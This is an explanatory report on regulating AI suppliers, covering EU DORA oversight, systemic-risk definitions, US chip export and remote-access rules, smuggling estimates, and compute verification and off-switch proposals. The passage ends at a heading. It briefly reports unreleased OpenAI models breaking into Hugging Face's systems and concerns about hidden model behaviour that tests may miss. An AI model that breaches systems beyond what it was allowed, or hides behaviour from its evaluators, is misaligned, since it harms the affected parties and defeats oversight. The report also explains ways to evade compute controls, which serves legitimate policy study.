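On 20 October 2025, a month before the EU published its list, Amazon's cloud had a failure in northern Virginia that lasted about 15 hours. Two automated processes interfered with each other and deleted the internet address records of a widely used database service. Amazon restored the database within about three hours, but services that relied on it took much longer to recover. The failure disrupted Snapchat, the payment app Venmo, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Lloyds Bank in Britain. A bank could thus lose services because of a fault on another continent, in a component its staff may never have heard of.

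More outages followed at Google Cloud in October 2026 and at Microsoft in November, according to První zprávy's *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií* (2026), a Czech news report on the Paris conference.

Regulators have also published several figures on how often outside suppliers are involved in incidents.

- Third parties cause a third of ICT failures, according to the first annual report under DORA, which Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, covers.
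- About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with a third-party provider, according to the European Central Bank (ECB) figures in EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026).
- In France, 60% of serious incidents involve outside providers directly or indirectly, Denis Beau of the French central bank told the Paris conference.

These figures count different things, so they don't conflict. The French share is probably the highest partly because it includes indirect involvement. The ECB also found that malicious actions caused a fairly small share of major incidents, which suggests that ordinary faults deserve at least as much attention as attacks. None of the figures counts AI suppliers separately, so the case for designating model developers rests mostly on how quickly banks are adopting their products.

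Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks already use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). The article also reports a concern that firms relying on similar models could all react in the same way. This could destabilise a market even while every supplier's service was working normally, so an overseer who checked only for outages would miss the problem.

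### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down, often because trouble at one institution spreads to others. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) connect this meaning to research on the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures set off others. The EU's AI Act instead uses the term for large-scale harm that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the products built on them.

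A mediocre model that every European bank used for payments could be a systemic risk in the financial sense but not under the AI Act, while the reverse could be true of a far more capable model with few users in finance.

Hacker and colleagues think the AI Act's definition is a mistake, because research on financial crises has long focused on how parts of a system interact. Much of their argument concerns the word "specific". If it meant that only the most advanced models could pose a type of risk, such as cyberattack, the definition would exclude many risks that older models also pose. If it meant only that the most advanced models had the relevant capability, even ordinary text generation could qualify. They find an intermediate reading most plausible, in which the most advanced models must make the risk significantly greater.

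On this reading, a serious risk doesn't count as systemic if older models pose it to the same degree. Hacker and colleagues give the example of "nudification", in which people use image models well behind the frontier to make sexualised pictures of real people. They also describe a "moving target problem", in which an older model can lose its systemic-risk status as developers release better ones, even if it is just as dangerous and people use it in the same way.

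They prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- gender-based violence and harm to public health or minors.

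A platform doesn't have to be technically advanced to fall under these rules, and the risks don't have to affect the EU market, as they do under the AI Act. A platform stays covered as long as it has enough users. Critics cited by Hacker and colleagues object that the DSA lists risks without a core definition, which leaves room for political pressure and for negotiation by the platforms.

The DSA's approach seems better suited to harms that grow with the number of users, but it would work badly for a model that is dangerous before it has any users. For example, the unreleased OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 would not have met any threshold based on the number of public users.

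Hacker and colleagues also propose avoiding this problem by defining systemic risk broadly and stating separately which models must follow the strictest rules. Lawmakers could still use training compute, test results or company size to limit which models those rules cover, for example to spare small firms the expense. The law would no longer imply that models outside these limits can't pose a systemic risk.

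Some of the hardest cases involve a model and a platform together. Hacker and colleagues discuss Grok, the AI model on the social network X, which produced sexual images of people without their consent on a large scale that were then shared on the platform. For models inside very large platforms, the AI Act presumes that a company which manages its risks under the Digital Services Act has met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant new risks emerge. Hacker and colleagues argue that this presumption can work only if the company assesses the model and the platform together.

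### Datasets, ownership and the public-utility model

The American legal scholar Julie Cohen argues in *Public Utility for What?* that American and European governments have concentrated on models and their uses and neglected the datasets behind them. Large platforms collect much of their data through software kits that other companies build into websites and apps, for instance to add a map or a login button. In practice, whoever controls a platform's protocols and data centres also controls this data.

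Cohen links two faults of generative AI, false information presented as fact and antisocial output, to these datasets. Platforms designed their systems to extract data about people's behaviour, which encouraged particular kinds of content and styles of communication. Models then learned from the results. If Cohen is right, testing a finished model addresses the cause indirectly at best, and it does not change who owns the data.

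Some scholars of law and political economy want to regulate AI's inputs as public utilities, like electricity and water. Their case is strongest for inputs that many businesses need and only a few companies control, because those companies can overcharge customers or shut out rivals. Utility regulators in the twentieth century set prices and required companies to treat users fairly. A similar rule for AI could require a cloud company to rent computing power to competing model developers on the same terms as to its own AI division. Licensing and access rules could widen access to training data, and structural separation could stop the owner of an input from competing with its customers.

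Cohen supports wider access to data centres and computing, but thinks the utility model solves only part of the problem. A regulator can make sure that every household gets electricity at a fair price without deciding whether it comes from coal or wind. Similarly, a rule that gives every developer access to a dataset does not improve the data. Cohen would add rules on how companies build datasets, including disclosure, and points to environmental law and critical infrastructure regulation as useful models.

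One objection to utility regulation is that it can entrench the companies it covers. Cohen notes that some of the loudest opponents of redesigning energy and water systems have been incumbents whose position depends on existing regulation. An AI utility might likewise resist a technology that needed fewer of its data centres. Cohen also warns that cheaper access to computing could make developers more dependent on large, centralised facilities. DORA might also entrench designated AI developers, though less strongly, if banks came to prefer them and smaller rivals couldn't afford the oversight.

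Cost is another objection. Even the UK's much lighter regime needs funding. *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (Financial News, 2026) reports that UK regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties. Suppliers that had to pay could pass the charge on to banks. Price regulation would be harder still, because a regulator would have to work out a fair return on chips that may be outdated within a few years, and a mistake could discourage companies from building more capacity.

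Accelerationists, who want faster AI development, argue that it needs more data, computing and energy, and that more powerful models will correct today's faults. On this view, limits on prices or data collection would delay those corrections. Cohen replies that more data of the same kind will make the faults worse, and that training on AI-generated data can degrade models, although researchers disagree about how serious that danger is. The rapid progress of AI models makes it hard to argue that more computing doesn't help, but it doesn't settle who should control the data or on what terms others can use it. Access rules therefore seem easier to defend for a proven chokepoint than for AI inputs in general.

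### Chinese open-weight models as a dependency

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report with the House Select Committee on China about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, consider this use a security risk.

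They studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the owner of the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of the figures. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. One version summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls each day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated replacing one of its models could take six months.

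The committees found that cost, easy customisation and strong performance were driving adoption, and that no American open-weight model offered the same combination. They also concluded that:

- much of the use is hard to track;
- Chinese developers' progress rests largely on capabilities extracted from American models;
- China promotes open-weight models deliberately to make other countries depend on them;
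- the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary tests may not detect.

These models are hard to track with maps built from contracts. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese model developer and had paid none of them. A register of ICT contracts like DORA's could therefore omit a model that a bank had downloaded for free, and spending figures would not include it either.

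The chairmen mainly compare Chinese AI models to telecoms equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about the companies in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay to remove it. The chairmen fear that removing Chinese AI models could also take years and cost billions of dollars.

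They recommend building an American alternative and finding out which models organisations are running. They also want companies and the government to share information about threats, and want to punish the illicit extraction of American models' capabilities. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they also warn American firms against building Chinese open-weight models into their products and systems.

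The strongest objections come from the committees' own evidence. The committees acknowledge that running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. DoorDash's six-month estimate applied to a single model embedded in a larger system, so it is weak evidence about the other models, and six months is much shorter than the years that the chairmen fear. A company can keep running a model it has downloaded if the developer withdraws it, but can't do so with a model it rents through an API. A sudden loss of service is therefore less likely with downloaded models than with most of the suppliers that DORA covers. Hidden behaviour remains possible and is probably the better reason for concern.

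Giving up the Chinese models would also be a loss for the companies, which have no American substitute with the same price and performance. Before the congressional report came out, Chinese industry experts made a similar point in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They called the inquiry political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest in this argument, but the committees' own findings about price support the warning about costs.

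### Continuity and capability

Financial regulators oversee suppliers mainly to keep services running. If the EU authorities designated OpenAI or Anthropic as a critical supplier, a lead overseer could check how the company manages its technology risks and recovers from failures. The company could do well on these checks even if its model could write malware for attacking the banks that use it, and a reliable service would also help criminals who use the model.

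The Brussels Times reports that Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, has said AI agents are beginning to look for weaknesses in systems that trading depends on. Under DORA's criteria, an overseer would ask how many banks rely on such an agent and how quickly they could replace it. Someone would have to test the agent itself to learn how well it finds weaknesses or what an attacker could do with it.

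## Controls on chips, data centres and rented computing

Governments also regulate AI's suppliers to keep computing power from certain customers, or to find out what the largest customers do with it. The United States relies heavily on such controls and rewrote them in November 2026.

### Four properties of compute

In 2024, Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out four properties that make compute easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Governments can detect it, because training a large model takes buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity. They can withhold it, because chips are physical objects that sellers can refuse to ship. They can count it, in chips or in FLOP. Finally, only a few companies supply it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, treats this last property as the basis of all hardware controls.

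Detection still works for the largest training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that a frontier run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, which would be very hard to hide. Smaller runs are getting easier to hide. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters by linking machines on different continents over ordinary internet connections. The machines in one such run, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, so an observer would have seen little of the constant traffic that normally reveals training. It's unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier training runs.

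Withholding chips has been less reliable. Chinese companies have obtained restricted chips through smugglers and rented others in foreign data centres. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that these two sources probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

Chips are easy to count. Researchers convert different chip models into "H100 equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does. Measuring what a developer did with its chips is harder. Ansari found that the EU and US rules relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

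Manufacturing remains highly concentrated, as the market shares of TSMC and ASML show. Belfield notes that each of the goods under nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Chip design has become less concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with computing power equal to 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. Controls that work through chip factories can cover these chips, unlike controls that depend on Nvidia's cooperation.

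### Export licences for advanced chips

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, a Commerce Department agency, issues the licences.

The seller checks whether the chip's performance exceeds the legal limit, where the chip is going, and where the buyer's ultimate parent company is based. If the rules cover the sale, the seller must get a licence from the bureau before shipping the chip. The bureau also keeps an Entity List of organisations that face extra restrictions.

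The policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have given allies easy access to chips and set quotas for most other countries. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell the powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) criticises this decision. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China under licence by November 2026.

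The scope of the rules has been in dispute. On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, although Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a gap in the rules.

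The current rule, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment on it until January 2027. It formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule. Sellers now need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies based in the US are exempt there if the seller reports the transactions. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted locations to have factories elsewhere make advanced chips for them.

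Licensing is effective only if regulators check buyers properly. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant. The firm's owners had links to a fund already on the department's trade blacklist.

### Identity checks on customers who rent computing

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could usually rent one abroad. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that export rules didn't apply to computing capacity provided through the cloud. The bureau reaffirmed this in 2014, long before anyone rented chips to train large language models. In August 2026, after the release of the Chinese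 model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice, a US agency began mapping how Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026).

The usual proposal is to borrow "know your customer" checks from banking. Before renting out a large amount of computing, the cloud company would check who the customer is, who ultimately owns that customer and what the chips will be used for. Ansari describes a version in which the company also adds up each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold. The company wouldn't need to look at the customer's data or code.

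President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those who trained large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The new rule brings back identity checks as a condition of exporting chips.

Suppose a data centre in Japan orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent half of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI company. The seller has to ask the data centre who its customers are and who owns them. Once the seller knows about the Chinese parent, it has to apply for a licence, and the bureau decides case by case. If the data centre signs the subsidiary only after the chips arrive, the data centre has to apply for the licence itself. The rule treats companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo the same way as Chinese ones.

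These duties start at 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already rent more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Online shops and social networks can keep renting chips for their commercial recommendation systems, which the bureau doesn't consider the same kind of threat.

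The threshold applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres that share work over a network. A Chinese company could therefore apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators without any of them needing a licence. Splitting the chips up this way would be awkward for training one large model but much less so for serving customers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out another gap, which is that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

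The rule has already affected the market. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. It's too early to tell whether the tenants will lose access to computing power or find it elsewhere.

### Reporting by large data centres

Executive Order 14110 also covered data centres. Companies had to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with fast network connections between the machines. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, so the requirement applied from around 100,000 H100s, over a hundred times the threshold in the new rental rule. The reporting requirement ended with the order, and the November 2026 rule doesn't restore it for data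 centres inside the United States because that rule concerns exports.

| Control | Who has to do what | US position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Sellers apply to the bureau before shipping advanced chips | In force since 2022, extended in November 2026 |
| Checks on customers who rent | Sellers and foreign data centres find out who owns large customers, and apply for a licence if the owner is Chinese | In force since 19 November 2026 |
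| Reports on foreign customers of US clouds | Cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Reports on large clusters | Operators tell the government what they have | Revoked in January 2025 |

Data centres could report a lot with little extra effort. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and with how much power and network traffic, because they need this for billing. Software trained on such records has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But those tests involved cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

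A customer could also split a training run between several cloud companies, much as money launderers split deposits to stay below a bank's reporting limit. The language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which its developers could in theory have divided into 58 runs of 10^22 FLOP. To catch this, cloud companies would have to share information about their customers, or a regulator would have to collect reports from every cloud company.

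### How many restricted chips reached China

Researchers have estimated chip diversion to China in several ways. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known smuggling cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) started from indictments and investigative reporting, which point to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, then allowed for undetected smuggling. Juniewicz compared customs records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues compared chip shipments with the data centres that companies report outside China.

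| Estimate | Period | Amount diverted | Share of China's AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips; median 140,000 | Median 10% of the training capacity acquired that year |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents; median 660,000 | About a third |
| Juniewicz | 2024–25 | About $3 billion of chips through Malaysia | Not estimated |
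| Nanos and colleagues | Up to December 2026 | Chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts | Not estimated |

The indictments and press investigations are good evidence for individual cases, but estimates of the total depend on guesses about how much smuggling went undetected. Gaps between countries' customs records can also have innocent causes. Nanos and colleagues found that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does, but much of this gap arises because China lists where goods were made, while Taiwan lists where it sends them. The category also includes ordinary servers, so they infer that many of the machines contain AI chips from the average price, which is $350,000 to $450,000 for those coming through Indonesia and Malaysia.

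One disputed case shows how hard it can be to locate chips after they are sold. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Chinese companies. Grunewald reports that Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 of them when it audited Megaspeed in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of the chips in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Government inspectors would probably also struggle to find chips if the manufacturer needs more than one attempt.

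Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Smuggled chips can be a tiny share of Nvidia's worldwide sales and still make up a third of China's compute. The share of China's compute matters more for judging the controls.

Renting computing abroad may soon matter more than smuggling chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts the computing that China rents abroad at 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast came out three weeks before the new US rule, so it is a useful baseline for judging the rule, which will have failed if Chinese rentals still reach that level.

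### What Chinese developers and chipmakers achieved

Chinese companies have built strong models under the controls. Gupta and Reddie point to DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, both trained on chips that complied with the export rules at the time. They conclude that limits on hardware don't reliably limit what a developer can build.

Some later successes are weaker evidence for this, because the developers may have used restricted chips. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents that describe Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, as renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. If a developer trains a model on smuggled chips, enforcement has failed, but the smuggling also suggests that the developer thought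 the chips were worth the effort of getting them.

Chinese chipmakers have also grown quickly. Mills reports that they held 41% of China's market for AI accelerator servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55%. Critics of the controls argue that the US closed a market to its own leading company and Chinese rivals took over the customers. Ansari cites a similar conclusion from a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues, in which very strict controls speed up innovation in the rival country and very loose ones let smuggling persist.

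Supporters of the controls reply that market share doesn't measure computing power. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei was aiming for 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025. Epoch AI judged these chips too prone to defects, and too thinly spread among developers, to train models at the largest scale. China was also investing heavily in its own chips to end its dependence on foreign ones, so some of the growth would probably have happened without the controls.

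The difference in scale supports this reply. If 660,000 H100 equivalents were a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, the total was about 2 million. Broadcom shipped that much computing power in TPUs alone in one quarter of 2026. Nvidia's B30A chip is more than 12 times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China. IFP, a think tank that favours controls, estimated that if the US allowed sales of the B30A to China, Chinese labs could have supercomputers as powerful as those of American labs at a similar cost.

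On these figures, the controls seem to have made computing scarcer and more expensive in China without preventing Chinese developers from building competitive models. How much they slowed those developers is much less certain, since nobody can observe what China would have built with unrestricted access.

### What inspectors could observe

A single government can impose export controls. If two rival governments agreed to limit training, each would want evidence that the other was complying, but neither would want to reveal its models. Most proposals for verifying compliance combine several kinds of observation.

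Inspectors could start by checking electricity use. A large data centre draws power steadily, and infrared images can show its heat even if the owner hasn't declared the site. But a climate simulation can draw as much power as AI training, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often inspectors monitoring power would confuse the two. Small projects wouldn't stand out. The language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

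Inspectors could also count chips. Each chip would get a unique identifier and a registry entry that records where it is from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors would then visit data centres and compare the chips there with the registry. This works only if the registry is complete, which would be hard to ensure for a country that makes its own chips.

A chip's location can be checked from a distance. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so

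greatest possible distance = (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds can be at most 600 kilometres away. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a response from there would take at least 30 milliseconds. A congested network can also delay a nearby chip's response, so a slow response doesn't prove that the chip is far away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

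Chips could also keep records. In one proposal, software on the chip regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and computes a short code, or fingerprint, from it. Inspectors later choose some chips at random, repeat part of the declared training on computers that both sides trust, and check whether the fingerprints match. The H100 already has counters for operations and memory use, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's firmware.

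Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms by how ready they were in April 2026. Some appear in more than one group because they have simple and demanding versions.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records; recognising training in cooperative data centres; power monitoring; trade data; physical inspections; refusing cloud access; export controls; legal duties to report compute |
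| Needs engineering but no new science | Identity checks; chip registries; location checks by software; proofs based on existing security features; limits on cluster size; fuller control of chip production |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counting of operations on the chip; proof of how a model was trained; built-in off-switches; remote disabling; licences enforced by the chip |
| Speculative | Training that starts only when several governments approve it cryptographically; networking limits built into chips |

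The mechanisms in the last two rows are proposals without working prototypes. They include the ones a treaty would need most, because billing records and ordinary reports depend on the cooperation of the party under inspection. Ansari cites an estimate that building the necessary features into chips would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four. A project that started in December 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, chip manufacturing may be less concentrated, which would make it harder for the countries that control it today to get everyone to adopt the new chips.

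An off-switch would work through a temporary licence. The chip carries thousands of small security circuits, each controlling a necessary part of its logic and counting down as the chip works. If the owner doesn't receive a new cryptographic licence in time, the circuits stop and the chip becomes unusable. One design needs about 40,000 transistors per circuit, so 10,000 circuits would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that such small circuits could also resist attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

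No chip can be completely safe from tampering by a government that owns it and has a specialised laboratory. Ansari proposes a lower standard, under which tampering may be possible but leaves traces that inspectors can find. Opening and altering thousands of chips one by one would be very expensive. A hidden flaw added at the factory is a more serious danger, since it would affect every chip in a production run.

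### Belfield's institutions and a compute "pause button"

Belfield's scheme has four institutions, each of which uses access to advanced chips as the reward for joining.

- **Domestic rules.** Developers notify their government before a frontier training run. Later they also submit a risk assessment, and eventually they may need approval. Auditors receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. A company that refuses can't build up a large stock of chips.
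- **An International AI Agency.** This body harmonises the domestic rules and checks compliance, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It also promotes research and shares the benefits of AI.
- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Only countries with certified domestic rules may import the most advanced chips. It would begin with a chip registry and random audits and add on-chip features later.
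- **A joint project.** The US and its allies carry out frontier training together with companies, at highly secure sites.

The order matters because each institution depends on information from an earlier one. The agency can't certify a country whose government doesn't know about the training runs there, and the chips agreement can't exclude countries until the agency has certified some. Belfield wrote in September 2024, when Executive Order 14110 still required American developers and data centres to report. The US has since removed that requirement, which was the first step, and neither the agency nor the agreement exists.

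Belfield says the case for the scheme depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge amounts of concentrated computing. The scheme would be much less useful if more efficient algorithms or training spread over many sites changed this.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments stop large training runs altogether. One of the paper's contributors belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt. The proposal combines hardware limits, tracking of chips and their buyers, and legal controls on exports and production. The paper compares it to a tax system. Governments would first define how much compute is allowed, as a tax code defines taxable income. Licences and caps on the chips would then block most violations in advance, much as employers withhold tax from wages, and audits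 would catch the rest.

For example, a developer with enough chips for a forbidden run would appear in the registry. Its chips would stop after a fixed number of operations, and inspectors would compare its records with its power use. Officials would lower the limit as better algorithms produced the same performance with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use broad capability tests to decide when to lower it, although they reject such tests as the main trigger because the tests can miss unknown dangers.

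They acknowledge that the political will is missing and that some of the hardware isn't ready. Without the hardware caps, the pause would depend on registries, export controls and inspections. This could still work for the few companies able to train frontier models, but a government determined to cheat would have more opportunities.

### Objections to regulating compute

Gupta and Reddie argue that officials wrongly believe AI's danger to national security grows with the compute used to train large language models, a belief they call the "LLM Mirage". Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters on small Nvidia computers about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200 chip. Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset, was made to train a model to find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. Chip controls are unlikely to stop either kind of system.

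Defenders can answer that compute controls are for general-purpose frontier models, and Belfield limits his proposals to these. That answer works less well for the US government, because its November rule lists advanced conventional weapons among the dangers it is meant to prevent. Gupta and Reddie would define weaponisation by a system's intended use or its demonstrated ability to cause harm, and test for it with regularly updated benchmarks. Their definition would cover small weapons systems, but someone would first have to find and test them, and a military has little reason to submit its own.

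They also argue that because the US never specified which harm the controls should prevent, officials could relax them for commercial reasons without showing that the danger had fallen. The H200 decision fits this account. The new rule is somewhat more specific, since it exempts recommendation systems on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat.

Other critics reject the comparison with nuclear weapons because uranium enrichment has few civilian uses, while hospitals, banks and universities all use AI chips. The scholar Milton Mueller argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing, so controlling it would require controlling computing in general. This overstates how much control the proposals need, because a rule for clusters of 100,000 chips would exempt nearly everyone's computers. His argument would be much stronger if developers learned to train frontier models on scattered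 machines. The nuclear comparison is also limited because the IAEA inspects countries that have consented and has no power to switch off their reactors, so it is a precedent for inspections but not for remote off-switches.

Off-switches would also give whoever controlled them great power over other countries. Ansari expects states that import chips to resist a system in which a few producers, led by the US, could disable their data centres. Within a country, detailed monitoring could expose trade secrets and private information, and established AI companies could use licensing to keep out competitors. Researchers have proposed requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, and designing chips that prove compliance without revealing the work they do. No one has designed the shared control in detail, and a government under suspicion could vote against its own punishment.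 Registries, inspections and reports from the largest data centres would concentrate much less power, and they don't need new chips.

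## Training-compute thresholds as a proxy for capability

Governments use export controls to restrict access to computing power, and several laws also use computing power to decide which models need safety rules. A training-compute threshold is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training above which a model falls under extra rules. It combines the infrastructure-based and capability-based approaches, because the regulator uses the amount of computing power that went into a model to guess what the model can do.

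Training compute was a good proxy for capability while developers improved their models mainly by making them larger. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the "scaling laws" behind this relationship. As developers add data and compute, a model's errors in predicting text fall along a fairly smooth curve, and lower errors usually go with better performance on practical tasks. Pretraining also made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to a 2025 essay by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind, so counting only pretraining compute captured nearly all of the total.

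### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is

C = 6ND

C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text the model trains on. The 6 is roughly the number of FLOP needed per parameter for each token. To predict a token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only those in use.

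Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and well below the 10^26 in American state laws. The developer can check the figure against the speed and running time of its chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, running at 40% of their top speed of about 10^15 operations per second each, would finish the run in 52 days and cost about $25 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. At that price, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10^26 about $140 million, not counting salaries or failed experiments.

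Suppose researchers find a training method three times as efficient. A developer could then build an equally capable model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. The EU would no longer presume that the model poses a systemic risk, even though it would be as useful or dangerous as before. A second gain of the same size would reduce the compute needed to 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Threefold gains seem realistic, although current public estimates are rough. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods multiplied effective compute by about three in 2026. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. A regulator who tested a new method in a small experiment could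 therefore badly underestimate its effect on a frontier model. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data needed to measure how gains vary with scale.

### The thresholds in law

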